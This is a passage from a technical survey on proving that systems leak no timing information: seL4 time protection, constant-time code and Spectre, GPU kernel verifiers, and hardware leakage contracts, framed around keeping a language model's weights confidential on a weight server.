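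The last condition matters because padding needs a safe end time. Sison, Buckley and colleagues, in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, which they presented in 2023, add up the worst cases. If the timer interrupt should arrive at time T₀, the next domain starts at

T₀ + w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃,

where w₀ is the longest delay that another interrupt can cause, w₁ the longest flush of shared kernel data from the outer caches, w₂ the longest reset of the core, and w₃ the longest time that the rest of the switch can take. The proof assumes that these figures are correct and does not derive them. According to the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), the seL4 group was still re-establishing its worst-case timing analysis for the 64-bit RISC-V kernel and looking for sound limits on how long single instructions take.

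Formalising the switch also exposed a weakness in the 2019 design, which relied on reading the kernel's shared data into the cache at each switch. As with the shared buffers that Sethu tested, the resulting cache state depends on an eviction rule that is hidden from software. Buckley and colleagues avoided the problem by using seL4's domain scheduler, which runs the domains in a fixed order for fixed times. Almost all of the shared data can then be split between domains, leaving little more than a pointer to the next domain in the schedule. The kernel always reads this pointer at the same point, and it contains no secret.

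They made other changes to ease the proof. The system now creates the kernel copies at start-up from a fixed configuration, whereas the 2019 system let a program create them at any time. This suits a dedicated weight server with a few permanent domains better than a cloud machine whose customers come and go. To check that the simpler design still worked, they measured the covert channel through the kernel again. It carried 9.6 millibits per symbol with one shared kernel and 0.1 millibits with separate kernels, which is no more than chance would produce.

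### Separating permitted from forbidden flows

Suppose a weight server runs the model in domain H, a filter in domain D inspects the model's outputs, and domain L connects to the network. The policy lets H send to D, and D send to L. It must not let H signal to L through a cache, or use timing to pass D more information than the permitted message contains.

The 2013 definition of security cannot express this, because it allows either no flow from one domain to another or a flow of everything the sender can observe. This is not a problem while the model contains only memory. Once the model also contains caches, allowing H to send to D would also allow the state of H's caches to flow to D, and the timing channel would count as a permitted flow.

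Sison and colleagues therefore specify exactly which part of the state each permission covers. In their definition, s and t are any two reachable states that agree on

1. the scheduler's state,
2. everything that the observer u can see, and
3. the information that the policy lets the running domain send to u in this step.

After one step from s and one step from t, u must again see the same thing in both resulting states. For a system call, the third item can include only the contents of memory, the call's arguments and the record of who may call whom. A permission can never include caches or the clock.

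The definition must also specify what counts as one step. Suppose that a domain v computes, sends a message to u, computes again, and sends a message to w. u may learn that the first message arrived, but not how many instructions v needed to prepare it. w should learn nothing about the first message. Sison and colleagues therefore give each observer its own version of the execution, in which everything between two events that concern the observer merges into one step.

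They proved that this property holds for every domain of a generic operating system, in about 7,900 lines of Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker also used to verify seL4. Applying the result to a real system requires showing that each of its system calls reveals only what the policy permits and that the hardware assumptions hold. As a test, they supplied a simple pair of system calls for broadcasting and receiving one-way messages.

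The property covers only what the operating system adds to a permitted flow, so D can still leak by itself. If the filter takes longer over some outputs than others, its timing may pass on a signal from H that its developers did not intend. Ruling that out requires a separate proof about the filter's code, for example that it follows the constant-time policy.

The seL4 proof effort has so far aimed only at complete isolation. Buckley and colleagues explain why even a simple one-way notification is hard to add. When A notifies B, the kernel writes to B's memory, and how long the write takes depends on the state of B's part of the cache. A can therefore learn about B by timing the call. Padding the call to a fixed length would hide the delay, but the addresses the kernel accessed would still leave traces on the core, where A continues to run.

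### The seL4 proofs in September 2026

Applying the theorem to seL4 requires a proof that the kernel satisfies the invariant. The researchers originally planned to add the touched-address set to seL4's abstract specification as an extra field, and to have each function record the addresses it might access. seL4 has two further specifications below the abstract one, a more detailed one derived from a Haskell program and a third derived from the C code. The researchers would then have had to prove that neither of these touched addresses outside the recorded set.

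Reading memory now changed the state of the model. Many existing proofs rely on certain functions changing nothing, and according to Sison, the new field broke this assumption more than 125 times. After the team had repaired some of the damage, more than 685 proofs were still broken. In *Updating L4v Invariants to Aid Time Protection Proofs*, a student thesis from the same group, Nair (2025) counts well over 900 breakages. The work needed an estimated one to two years, and at least nine months of it remained when the team put it on hold. The lower levels would have caused further breakages because they use addresses that do not exist in the abstract specification, such as those of the kernel's global variables.

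The replacement gives each domain a fixed set of all the addresses in its cache colours, and no longer records accesses at this level. A new invariant requires kernel objects in a domain's colours to refer only to addresses in those colours. The kernel reaches its objects by following references, so if it starts inside the set, it stays there. In the example above, B's set is always {2, 3, 6, 7}, and the invariant prevents the object at address 2 from referring to address 5. Reading memory no longer changes the model, which removes the main cause of the breakages.

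This invariant does not hold while the system starts, because the first program is handing out resources to every domain. Nair therefore assumed that the start-up code leaves the machine in a state that satisfies the invariant. The 2013 proof relied on a similar assumption about how the start-up code distributes access rights. Nair proved that a sample of the functions in the abstract specification preserve the invariant.

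Liang's companion thesis, *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (2025), deals with the C code. The C specification already attaches a check to each use of a pointer, and Liang extended this check to require that the address lie in the running domain's partition. For a small part of the kernel, Liang proved that the check succeeds if the Haskell-level specification meets certain assumptions, and argued that the method would scale to the rest. Proofcraft, a company that works on seL4's proofs, also planned to account for touched addresses in the C code as part of its multicore verification work, but had not begun by November 2025.

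In September 2026, Sison reported that the team had connected the abstract specification to the time-protection theorem except for the invariant, whose proof was in progress. The refinement proofs and the proof for the C code were also unfinished. The general theorem is proved, but the proof that seL4 meets its conditions is incomplete.

### AI tools and the remaining proof work

Much of the remaining work is proving many similar lemmas, and AI systems became much better at this in 2026. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained a language model with about seven billion parameters on seL4's existing Isabelle proofs. Their system uses the model to generate possible next steps, tries them in Isabelle, repairs some that fail, and discards any that lead to a statement with a counterexample. It proved 2,167 seL4 theorems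 that were not in its training data, or 77.6% of the test set. Sledgehammer, Isabelle's own automatic prover, proved 40.3%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, used a different method, training a model of similar size to write a whole proof at once and explain each step. The model proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result they cite is GPT-4's 27.06% on a different set of 340 theorems. *PROMISE* (2026) also tests on seL4, using a benchmark of 223 theorems.

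These percentages overstate how much of the work the tools can take over, because many seL4 proofs are short. He and colleagues' system proved only about 20% of theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines, and the theorems it proved in total account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. They estimate that the system would save 79.8% of proof-writing effort if people began each proof and the system finished it, but nearly all of that saving comes from the 77.6% of theorems that the system proves without help.

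These systems used small models, so AI can probably do better than their results. He and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 one seL4 theorem with a three-line proof, and both failed to prove it, but those models are now about a year old. Isabelle checks every proof, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make a false theorem pass. However, the tests supplied the statements to prove. In the time-protection project, finding a better invariant saved the most work because it made hundreds of repairs unnecessary.

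### What a finished proof would leave out

The planned theorem covers a single processor core and assumes that the core does not run hardware threads from different domains at the same time. Such threads would share the core's caches and predictors while running, so a reset could not separate them. For this reason, Heiser and colleagues call hyperthreading, Intel's form of running several threads on one core, fundamentally insecure.

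The theorem does not cover the interconnects between cores and memory, or the memory controllers that schedule each access, so a Trojan could still signal to another core through its use of bandwidth. The usual reason for accepting this in a cloud is that a Trojan can send data out over the network anyway. That reason is weaker for a weight server whose operator strictly limits what it may send, because a covert channel to a co-tenant could then be the easiest way to get data out. Heiser and colleagues thought accidental leaks through interconnects were unlikely because the traffic does not reveal which addresses a program uses. The theorem also does not cover physical channels such as power draw.

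The model does not include accelerators, but its structure allows more hardware to be added. According to Buckley and colleagues, a component that the kernel completely resets at each switch could be added to the on-core state, and the proof would need no details of how programs use it. For a component that the kernel partitions, the proof would only have to show that each access goes to the right partition. An accelerator may fit neither description, because it can keep computing and using memory bandwidth after the host processor has switched to another domain. A reset at the switch would have to wait for the computation to finish or interrupt it.

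## Constant-time code and the kernels that run a language model

Time protection does not help when a program's own running time depends on a secret, as with the loop that counted up to the secret number h. A remote client can time the server's answers without sharing its hardware. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) points out that better processor design cannot fully prevent such leaks either. The only remedy is to change the program, unless something holds back every answer until a fixed time.

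### The constant-time policy

People who write cryptographic software have faced this problem for decades, because attackers have repeatedly recovered keys by timing encryption programs. Their usual defence is the constant-time policy, under which none of the following may depend on a secret:

- the outcome of a branch, including the number of times a loop runs
- the address of a memory access
- the inputs to an instruction whose duration varies with its inputs.

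Despite the name, a constant-time program's running time may vary, as long as the variation does not depend on secret data.

Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations*, illustrate the rules with a function that copies k elements from an array of n elements, starting at a secret position s. The numbers n and k are public. In simplified form, the leaking version is:

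```
j := 0
for i from 0 to n-1:
    if s <= i and i < s + k:
        out[j] := in[i]
        j := j + 1
```

The loop always runs n times, but the branch's outcome changes when i reaches s, which breaks the rule on branches. A programmer could replace the branch with a mask, a number whose bits are all ones inside the range and all zeros outside it. The program would still write to out[j], and j would stay at 0 until i reached s, so an attacker watching the cache could learn s from the addresses. Using a remainder operation to update j would avoid a branch, but it may also break the rule on inputs, since division on some Intel processors takes longer for numbers with more digits.

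The repaired version avoids all three leaks:

```
for j from 0 to k-1: out[j] := 0
for i from 0 to n-1:
    for j from 0 to k-1:
        out[j] := out[j] OR (in[i] AND mask(i = s + j))
```

Here mask uses only bitwise arithmetic, and the program visits every pair of i and j in the same order whatever s is. This takes n × k steps instead of n, so copying 16 elements out of 1,000 takes 16,000 steps.

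The constant-time policy is a form of noninterference. Its observation function returns a trace of every branch outcome, every address and the relevant instruction inputs. The trace contains no durations, so a proof needs no model of hardware speed, but someone still has to show that the processor leaks nothing beyond the trace.

Almeida and colleagues also allow a program to leak what its result reveals anyway. Write in(s) for the public inputs of a run that starts in state s, and out(s) for its public outputs. For all s and t,

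if in(s) = in(t) and out(s) = out(t), then trace(s) = trace(t).

For example, a decryption function in the NaCl library returns early if a message is not authentic. That branch depends on the secret key, but the caller learns of the failure anyway.

This exception matters for language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until they produce an end marker. The number of steps depends on the weights, but a client who receives the text can already count the tokens. A co-tenant never sees the text, so out returns nothing for that observer and the same loop breaks the policy.

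### Checking programs and compilers

Most verification tools examine one run of a program at a time, but the policy compares two. Self-composition solves this by combining both runs into a single program, each with its own copy of the variables. Almeida and colleagues' tool, ct-verif, uses an efficient version of this. Before each branch on a condition b, it inserts a check that b equals b′, the condition's value in the other run. It checks addresses the same way. For the leaking function above, the check fails at i = 3 if s is 3 in one run and 5 in the other.

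If the check succeeds, both runs take the same branch, so the combined program has no more paths than the original. Almeida and colleagues proved in the Coq proof assistant that, setting aside the exception for public outputs, a program is constant-time exactly when its combined program passes every check. The tool verified NaCl's SHA-512 block function, about 20,000 lines in the checker's own language, in under 45 seconds.

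ct-verif checks branches and addresses but not instruction inputs. It also works on LLVM code, an intermediate form that some compilers produce before the final machine code, and the remaining compilation steps can add leaks. Daniel, Bardin and Rezk (2019), in *Binsec/Rel*, therefore built a tool that analyses finished x86 and Arm programs. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and asks a solver which values are possible. Where a value might differ between two runs, the tool keeps a pair of formulas, and otherwise it keeps only one.

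Suppose x is secret and y is public in this program:

```
if y then return 0
else return tab[x]
```

The tool has a single formula for y, so it can conclude that the branch is safe without calling the solver. It has a pair of formulas for x, and the solver finds that x = 0 and x = 1 lead to different addresses.

Daniel and colleagues tested 338 cryptographic samples, 296 of which other researchers had already verified at a higher level. They found that GCC with optimisation switched off, and the last stages of the Clang compiler, can introduce leaks that a checker of LLVM code cannot detect. Their own tool verifies a program only up to a chosen depth of execution.

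If the compiler provably preserves the constant-time policy, there is no need to check every compiled program. A compiler correctness proof does not establish this, because refinement does not preserve secrecy. The compiled program can return the right results and still contain a new branch on a secret. *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2020) modifies CompCert, a C compiler that already had a machine-checked correctness proof, and proves that the modified compiler turns constant-time programs into constant-time programs. The new proof reuses as much of the existing one as possible. The compiler for Jasmin, a language for fast cryptographic code, has the same property.

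Most software does not go through either compiler. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) cites a working attack made possible when Clang undid a countermeasure in the reference implementation of ML-KEM, a key-exchange method meant to resist quantum computers.

### Spectre and speculative constant-time

The policy considers only the instructions that a program is supposed to execute. When a processor speculates past a branch and has predicted the outcome wrongly, it discards the results but leaves the cache as it is. The first Spectre attack exploits code like this:

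```
if input < size(A):
    y := A[input]
    z := B[y]
```

Suppose everything in A and B is public, and secret data lies beyond the end of A. An attacker trains the processor to predict that the check will succeed, then supplies an input that is too large. Before the processor detects the misprediction, it reads a secret value into y and reads B at an address that depends on y. The attacker can then use the cache to determine which part of B was read. The program satisfies the constant-time policy because no correct run of it reads a secret. On the host processor of a weight server, the data beyond A could include weights on their way to an accelerator, or the key that decrypts them.

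Speculative constant-time closes this gap by giving the attacker control of the predictions. If d is any sequence of predictions, two runs that differ only in the secret must satisfy

trace(s, d) = trace(t, d),

where the trace now includes instructions that the processor executes by mistake and later discards.

The simplest way to meet this condition is to put a fence, an instruction that stops speculation, after every branch, but this is slow. Speculative load hardening is faster. The program keeps a flag that is normally zero and becomes all ones when the processor has mispredicted a branch. It updates the flag with a conditional move, which the processor does not predict. The program combines the flag with each loaded value, which replaces the value with a harmless default if the flag is set. A selective version adds this protection only where a secret could leak, and slows a fast implementation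 of ML-KEM by about 1%.

Compilers can remove this protection too. The flag never changes anything in a correct run, and Arranz Olmos and colleagues showed that GCC deletes it even at its lowest level of optimisation. Turning optimisation off does not solve the problem, because GCC then keeps more variables in memory, and the extra memory accesses can leak under speculation. Even Jasmin's compiler broke the property in one example by reusing an array's memory.

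In response, they built a small compiler modelled on Jasmin's and proved in Coq that its nine passes preserve speculative constant-time. They also tightened the checker for Jasmin programs, and the existing cryptographic library needed only small changes to pass the stricter check. The proof covers attacks that exploit branch prediction, but not other forms of Spectre.

### Model weights as the secret

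To apply the policy to a language model, take the weights as the secret and the model's shape (the number of layers and the size of each matrix) as public. Much of the work consists of multiplying a weight matrix W by a vector x:

```
for i from 0 to m-1:
    y[i] := 0
    for j from 0 to n-1:
        y[i] := y[i] + W[i][j] * x[j]
```

The loop limits m and n are public, and every address depends only on i and j. The program therefore satisfies the rules on branches and addresses for any weights. The weights are used only as inputs to multiplications and additions, so the remaining rule holds if the accelerator's arithmetic takes the same time for all numbers.

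This changes if the program skips zeros to save work. A common sparse format stores the nonzero values row by row, along with the column of each value and the place in the list where each row starts. The table compares two matrices, A and B, which both give the output (10, 22) when x is (4, 5, 6).

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the matrix | (0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 3) | (0, 2, 0) and (5.5, 0, 0) |
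| Dense: positions of x that the program reads | 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 |
| Dense: multiplications | 6 | 6 |
| Sparse: stored values | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 5.5 |
| Sparse: stored columns | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Sparse: row starts, then the end | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Sparse: positions of x that the program reads | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Sparse: multiplications | 3 | 2 |

Since the outputs are equal, the policy requires equal traces. The dense program produces them, but the sparse program does not, because its loop for the second row runs twice for A and once for B, and it reads different positions of x. Storing the same number of entries in every row would make the loop counts equal, but the addresses would still show which columns hold nonzero weights.

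The sparse trace reveals the positions of the nonzero weights but not their values. An operator could therefore declare the positions public and keep only the values secret. This would give away a small but real part of the secret. If half the entries are zero, the positions contain at most one bit per matrix entry, while 16-bit values contain up to eight bits per entry, averaged over all entries.

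Mixture-of-experts models raise a similar problem. Some of their layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. With two experts and router weights r₁ and r₂, the model runs the first expert if

(r₁ − r₂) · x > 0,

where x is the model's internal representation of the token. An observer who can tell which expert ran learns the sign of this expression, a fact about the weights that the text may not reveal. Even if the experts are the same size and take equally long, they occupy different memory, so the addresses differ. Running every expert and multiplying the unwanted results by zero would satisfy the policy. In a model that normally runs two of eight experts, this would take four times as much expert computation and defeat the purpose of the design.

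With early exit, a model skips its remaining layers once an intermediate result looks certain enough. The number of layers it runs depends on the weights, and a client can estimate that number from the delay before each token.

In speculative decoding, which is unrelated to Spectre, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. The number of tokens it accepts depends on the weights of both models, and a client may be able to infer that number from how many tokens arrive at once. The same text can arrive in different patterns with different draft models, so the exception for public outputs does not cover this leak. An operator could add the number of accepted tokens to the public outputs, but would then need a separate argument about how much those numbers reveal.

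### What GPU kernel verifiers prove

A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads on a graphics processor execute at the same time, and is unrelated to an operating-system kernel such as seL4. Tools for verifying GPU kernels have existed for years. One of them, *GPUVerify*, described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), proves that a kernel has no data races, in which one thread writes to a memory location while another uses it without coordination.

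Interest has grown because AI systems now write many GPU kernels and the usual tests miss faults. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) applied stricter tests to 2,638 machine-written kernels that another system had accepted. Of these, 39.5% were wrong in ways that rounding could not explain. Most of the failures occurred when the input contained infinities or invalid numbers. Without that test, the figure is 8.7%.

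Several recent verifiers check whether an optimised GPU kernel computes the same function as a simpler reference. One of them, Volta, which Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, comes close to enforcing part of the constant-time policy. It accepts only kernels in which every branch and address is known before the kernel runs, so an accepted kernel follows the same branches and reads the same addresses whatever the weights are.

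This is a side effect of how Volta works, and it has gaps. Volta treats arithmetic operations as black boxes, so an operation such as taking a maximum could contain a hidden branch. Driscoll and colleagues also checked only one block of threads per kernel in their evaluation, on the grounds that blocks can be checked independently.

They argue that efficient machine-learning kernels usually meet Volta's conditions, and cite a survey in which 52 of 76 sample GPU programs made the same memory accesses for all inputs. The exceptions they name include the sorting kernels that select experts in mixture-of-experts models, where the result of each comparison determines what the program does next. Volta therefore rejects some of the same code that breaks the constant-time policy.

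*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) handles newer kernels in which some threads fetch data while others compute. It proves that threads synchronise correctly, that no races occur, that no thread uses memory after the kernel has released it, and that the results match a reference. In tests on 189 configurations from widely used libraries, it verified 105 and flagged possible faults in 64, several of which developers then confirmed and fixed. It could not handle 17, all because their branches depended on data.

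SentryWard does not allow branches to depend on the contents of tensors (the arrays of numbers a model works on), but it does allow memory addresses to depend on them. Such an address does not necessarily break the constant-time policy, because it might come from a table of where the server stored earlier tokens, which need not depend on the weights. To check whether an address breaks the policy, a tool would have to track which values derive from the weights. SentryWard's proofs also hold for every order in which the threads might run, so they show that timing cannot change the result. They do not rule out the weights affecting how long the computation takes.

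*KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, proves memory safety and the absence of races. It uses a language model to write the annotations that a conventional verifier needs. Of 740 programs, the system verified 84, reported potential bugs in 582 and reached no conclusion on 74. Most of the potential bugs were integer overflows or misaligned memory accesses, which may occur only for unusual inputs.

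Memory safety matters for confidentiality even though it does not cover timing. In one example, a kernel reads seven numbers past the end of a one-element array, which could bring unrelated data into the computation. The proofs need not make kernels slow. When an AI agent had to produce verified code, its kernels ran at 99% of the speed of those it produced without that requirement.

*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) offers a more general method than these tools, which restrict branches or leave results unchecked. PTX is the assembly language that NVIDIA documents for its GPUs, and Lean is a proof assistant. The paper's model allows branches to depend on data, and the paper uses it to prove that a small two-expert mixture-of-experts layer computes the right results. The proof takes 5,722 lines for 120 hand-written instructions.

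Koska and colleagues' model records each thread's position in the program and the addresses it reads and writes, so one could in principle use the model to state the rules on branches and addresses by comparing two runs with different weights. They prove only that the outputs are correct, treating numbers as exact reals, and their model does not represent time.

A constant-time proof for PTX would still face the problem that Daniel and colleagues found below LLVM, because NVIDIA's own compiler translates PTX into the machine code that the GPU runs. Wu and colleagues found a case where this compiler added a wait that the PTX code lacked. The wait helped, but it shows that the final instructions can differ from the PTX in ways that affect timing. Driscoll and colleagues note that PTX is the lowest level NVIDIA documents, so a tool like Binsec/Rel for these GPUs would have to analyse an undocumented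 instruction set.

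## Leakage contracts between software and the processor

A proof that code follows the constant-time policy is useful only on a processor whose timing depends on nothing but branches, addresses and the inputs of certain instructions. A leakage contract adds such a guarantee to the instruction set by listing, for each instruction, the information that the processor's timing may reveal.

### A divider with two speeds

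Reineke explains contracts with a toy instruction set that has two instructions. The li instruction loads a constant into a register, and div divides one register by another. A division takes 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1, and 32 cycles otherwise. The dividend does not affect the timing.

The attacker in this example sees in every cycle whether an instruction retires, meaning it finishes and its result becomes final. If a program divides 100 by a secret number, the attacker can tell a secret of 1 from a secret of 7, but not 7 from 8.

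A contract is a set of atoms. Each atom pairs a type of instruction with a piece of information that the instruction exposes, such as the value of one operand. The contract trace of a run is the list of everything its instructions expose. Take a contract whose only atom exposes the divisor of each division, and this program:

```
li  R2, 7
div R3, R1, R2
```

The first instruction exposes nothing and the second exposes 7. R1 never appears in the trace, so it may hold a secret. The table compares three possible contracts for this processor.

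| What a division exposes | Does the processor satisfy the contract? | What may be secret in a division |
|---|---|---|
| The dividend | No, because divisors 0 and 42 take different times but give the same trace | No guarantee |
| The divisor | Yes | The dividend |
| Whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | Yes | The dividend, and any divisor known not to be 0 or 1 |

Researchers call a contract sound for a processor if it captures every leak, and precise if it exposes little that the processor does not leak. A contract that exposes every operand of every instruction is sound for this processor, but it would rule out any program that computes with secrets.

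### Combining a proof about code with a proof about a chip

Let C(s) be the contract trace of a run that starts in state s, and A(s) the attacker's observations in every cycle of that run. A processor satisfies a contract if, for all starting states s and t with the same microarchitectural state,

if C(s) = C(t), then A(s) = A(t).

A program is safe under the contract if C(s) = C(t) for all states s and t that contain this program and differ only in secret data.

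Suppose a safe program runs on a processor that satisfies the contract, once from s and once from t, two states that differ only in secret data. C(s) equals C(t) because the program is safe, and A(s) then equals A(t) because the processor satisfies the contract. The attacker therefore sees the same thing in every cycle whatever the secret is, which is noninterference with time included in the observation function.

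A leakage contract divides the work between programmers and chip designers. Checking ten programs on five chips directly would take 50 proofs. If all five chips satisfy one contract, the same check takes ten proofs about programs and five about chips.

Both runs have to start from the same microarchitectural state, so the result does not apply if an earlier program left traces of the secret in the cache. A reset such as fence.t could make the starting state the same for the state on the core.

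The result also holds only for the attacker in the definition of A. Two memory accesses that both miss the cache may take the same time but fill different cache sets. An attacker who sees only when instructions retire cannot tell them apart, but a co-tenant who probes the cache can.

### Granite and the zero-skip multiplier

*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) proves in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) that a pipelined processor satisfies a contract of this kind. The processor executes a selection of RISC-V instructions in four stages, predicts branches and handles interrupts. Lau and colleagues described it at register-transfer level (RTL), the cycle-by-cycle description from which engineers build a chip. Earlier tools checked only for leaks, on the assumption that the processor computes correct results, whereas *Granite* proves correctness and the leakage contract together.

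Their main difficulty was that refinement does not preserve secrecy. If a specification lets designers choose the instruction after which the processor responds to an interrupt, a processor could meet the specification and still reveal a secret bit by responding at once when the bit is 1 and waiting when it is 0.

The seL4 researchers had avoided this problem by fixing every visible choice in the specification. Granite instead requires each choice that affects timing to be a function of public information. The proof only has to show that such a function exists.

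A multiplier illustrates the method. It returns a result in one cycle if either operand is zero, and in n cycles otherwise. The contract allows timing to reveal whether an operand is zero, but nothing else about the operands. The multiplier's specification has three parts:

- A list of waiting requests defines the correct results: the multiplier must return the products in the order in which the requests arrived.
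- A function called the driver decides when the multiplier can accept a request and when a result is ready. Its input is a history of clock ticks, requests and collected results, in which each request appears only as one bit that records whether an operand was zero.
- A function called the witness gives the value on the output wires while no result is ready. This value may depend on secrets, so the rest of the processor must ignore it.

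A multiplier meets the specification if some driver and witness make the specification behave exactly like the multiplier. Suppose n is 4, and compare the intended design with a faulty one that also takes a shortcut when an operand is 1.

| Operands | Is an operand zero? | Intended design | Faulty design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 57 | Yes | 1 cycle | 1 cycle |
| 6 and 7 | No | 4 cycles | 4 cycles |
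| 1 and 57 | No | 4 cycles | 1 cycle |

For the faulty design, the last two rows have the same public bit but different durations. No function of that bit can produce both durations, so no driver exists and the proof fails. A designer who changed n to 3, or used another multiplication algorithm, could still meet the specification.

Lau and colleagues show that a driver exists for the intended design by using a second copy of the multiplier as the driver. They feed it made-up operands, which are two zeros if the public bit records a zero and two fixed nonzero numbers otherwise. The copy computes the wrong products, but it finishes in the same cycle as the real multiplier. The proof shows that if the two multipliers agree in one cycle on everything that affects timing, they still agree in the next.

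### A shadow copy of the whole core

The proof for the whole processor uses the same idea. It compares the real core with a shadow core, a copy whose data memory starts with dummy values such as zeros. The shadow core exists only in the proof, so it adds nothing to the chip.

The program is public, so both cores fetch and decode the same instructions. Their registers hold different data, which could make their timing diverge when they execute those instructions. At that point, the proof replaces four kinds of value in the shadow core with information from the contract trace:

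1. whether a branch is taken
2. the address of a load or store
3. the multiplier's operands, which the proof makes up from the zero bit as before
4. the values that the program writes to two interrupt registers.

With these replacements, the shadow core stalls, predicts and retires instructions in the same cycles as the real one. Since the shadow core uses only public data and the contract trace, the real core's timing cannot depend on anything else.

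The proof rules out Spectre without mentioning it because the trace contains only instructions that the program was supposed to execute. If the processor mispredicts a branch and then loads from a secret address, its timing changes. That load is not in the contract trace, so the shadow core has no public address to use in place of the secret one and cannot match the processor's timing.

For the same reason, the proof must wait to use an instruction's entry in the trace until no older instruction can cancel that instruction through a misprediction, an exception or an interrupt. In this core, that is true once the instruction is next in line to execute, it was fetched on the correct path, and no older instruction is waiting to write back a result.

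The fourth replacement was not in the original plan. Lau and colleagues started with a contract that exposed branch outcomes, addresses and the zero bit, but they could not complete the proof because of two control registers. The mie register controls which interrupts the processor accepts, and mtvec holds the address to which the processor jumps when it takes one. If a program writes a secret to mtvec, the next interrupt sends the processor to an address that depends on the secret, even though the program does not branch on it.

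They therefore added a clause that exposes whatever a program writes to these registers. Earlier work that verified constant-time software down to RISC-V instructions had missed this leak. Lau and colleagues explain that reasoning about instructions alone does not force anyone to consider it.

### From a Salsa20 binary to the circuit

To connect the processor proof to real software, the researchers took an existing constant-time C implementation of the encryption algorithm Salsa20 and compiled it with a standard RISC-V compiler. They then ran a checker on the binary. The checker steps through the program and labels each register and each byte of memory as either secret, or public with a known value. It rejects any program that might break the constant-time policy. For Salsa20, it treated all data in memory as secret, including the key and the message, and took less than a second.

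They proved that the checker accepts only programs that are constant-time under the contract. Combining this with the processor proof gives one theorem. Let P be the binary, let k₁ and k₂ be any two versions of the secret data, and let Aₙ be the attacker's observations over the first n clock cycles. For every n,

Aₙ(P, k₁) = Aₙ(P, k₂).

The attacker here watches the processor's external bus and sees in every cycle whether each side is ready to send or receive. The data on the bus counts as secret, so the theorem concerns only when the processor communicates.

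The contract served as an intermediate step in the proof and does not appear in this theorem, so a mistake in it could have made the proof fail but could not make the theorem false. The theorem does not depend on the compiler either, because the checker examined the compiler's output. However, the checker cannot analyse interrupt handlers, and it recognises the end of a program by an idle loop with interrupts switched off.

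Some things remain on trust:

- **Memory.** The proof uses a simple model in which response time may depend on addresses but not on stored data. The researchers did not verify caches or any other part of a memory hierarchy.
- **Translation.** A program of about 200 lines converts the verified design into SystemVerilog, a standard hardware language. Nobody has verified this program.
- **The statement itself.** Someone has to check that the theorem's definition of the attacker and its model of the outside world are reasonable. The proof also relies on Rocq's own proof checker.
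- **The contract, when there is no software proof.** Anyone who uses only the processor theorem must also trust about 700 lines that define the instructions and what they expose.

The proof covers a single hardware thread running programs that cannot modify their own instructions. It excludes power draw, electromagnetic emissions, physical access and any timing differences within a clock cycle. It also assumes that the whole design runs on one clock, whereas large chips usually have several. Lau and colleagues consider the single-clock assumption a deeper limitation than the small instruction set, because their method needs deterministic hardware and it is unclear how to extend it to parts with separate clocks.

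They confirmed that standard tools can turn the design into a circuit for an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, but have not tested it in a complete system. The method worked well when the design changed. Adding branch prediction took less than a day and left the specification unchanged. A second processor with a different structure needed a largely new proof but almost the same specification.

### What automatic tools can prove

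Rocq proofs need experts, so other researchers have tried to automate the work. *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) presents LeaVe, a tool that takes a processor's RTL and a proposed contract as input.

LeaVe places two copies of the processor side by side and gives them different data but equal contract traces. It starts with a long list of guesses, each saying that a particular register or wire always has the same value in both copies. A solver looks for counterexamples, and LeaVe discards every guess that fails. If the remaining guesses imply that both copies always retire instructions in the same cycle, the processor satisfies the contract.

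The team applied LeaVe to three small open-source RISC-V designs. DarkRISCV leaks the least, because its timing reveals only which instructions the program executes. Sodor, a teaching processor, also reveals the outcome of branches, because it always predicts that a branch will not be taken. Even a branch to the next instruction leaks its outcome. The program continues at the same place either way, but the processor loses time if the branch is taken.

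Division on Ibex, a production-quality core, behaves much like Reineke's toy divider, taking 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 and 37 cycles otherwise. Ibex also splits a misaligned memory access into two accesses, so its contract has to expose alignment too. The proof for the standard version took about 25 hours.

LeaVe assumes that the processor computes correct results and that no interrupts or exceptions occur, so it could not have found the missing clause about interrupt registers.

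With LeaVe, the user has to propose the contract. Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors*, automated this step as well. Their tool, LeaSyn, works as follows:

1. It generates many pairs of short runs and simulates them to find which pairs differ in timing.
2. From a list of possible atoms, it chooses a set that separates every pair with different timing and as few of the other pairs as possible.
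3. It searches for a leak that this contract misses, up to a limited number of cycles. If it finds one, it adds the new pair to its tests and chooses again.
4. When it finds no more leaks, it asks LeaVe for a proof without a limit on the number of cycles.

LeaSyn found and proved contracts for six versions of the same three designs, each in less than 48 hours. Wang and colleagues took the test pairs that each contract separates and measured precision as the share that the attacker can also separate. Five of the contracts scored at least 0.998.

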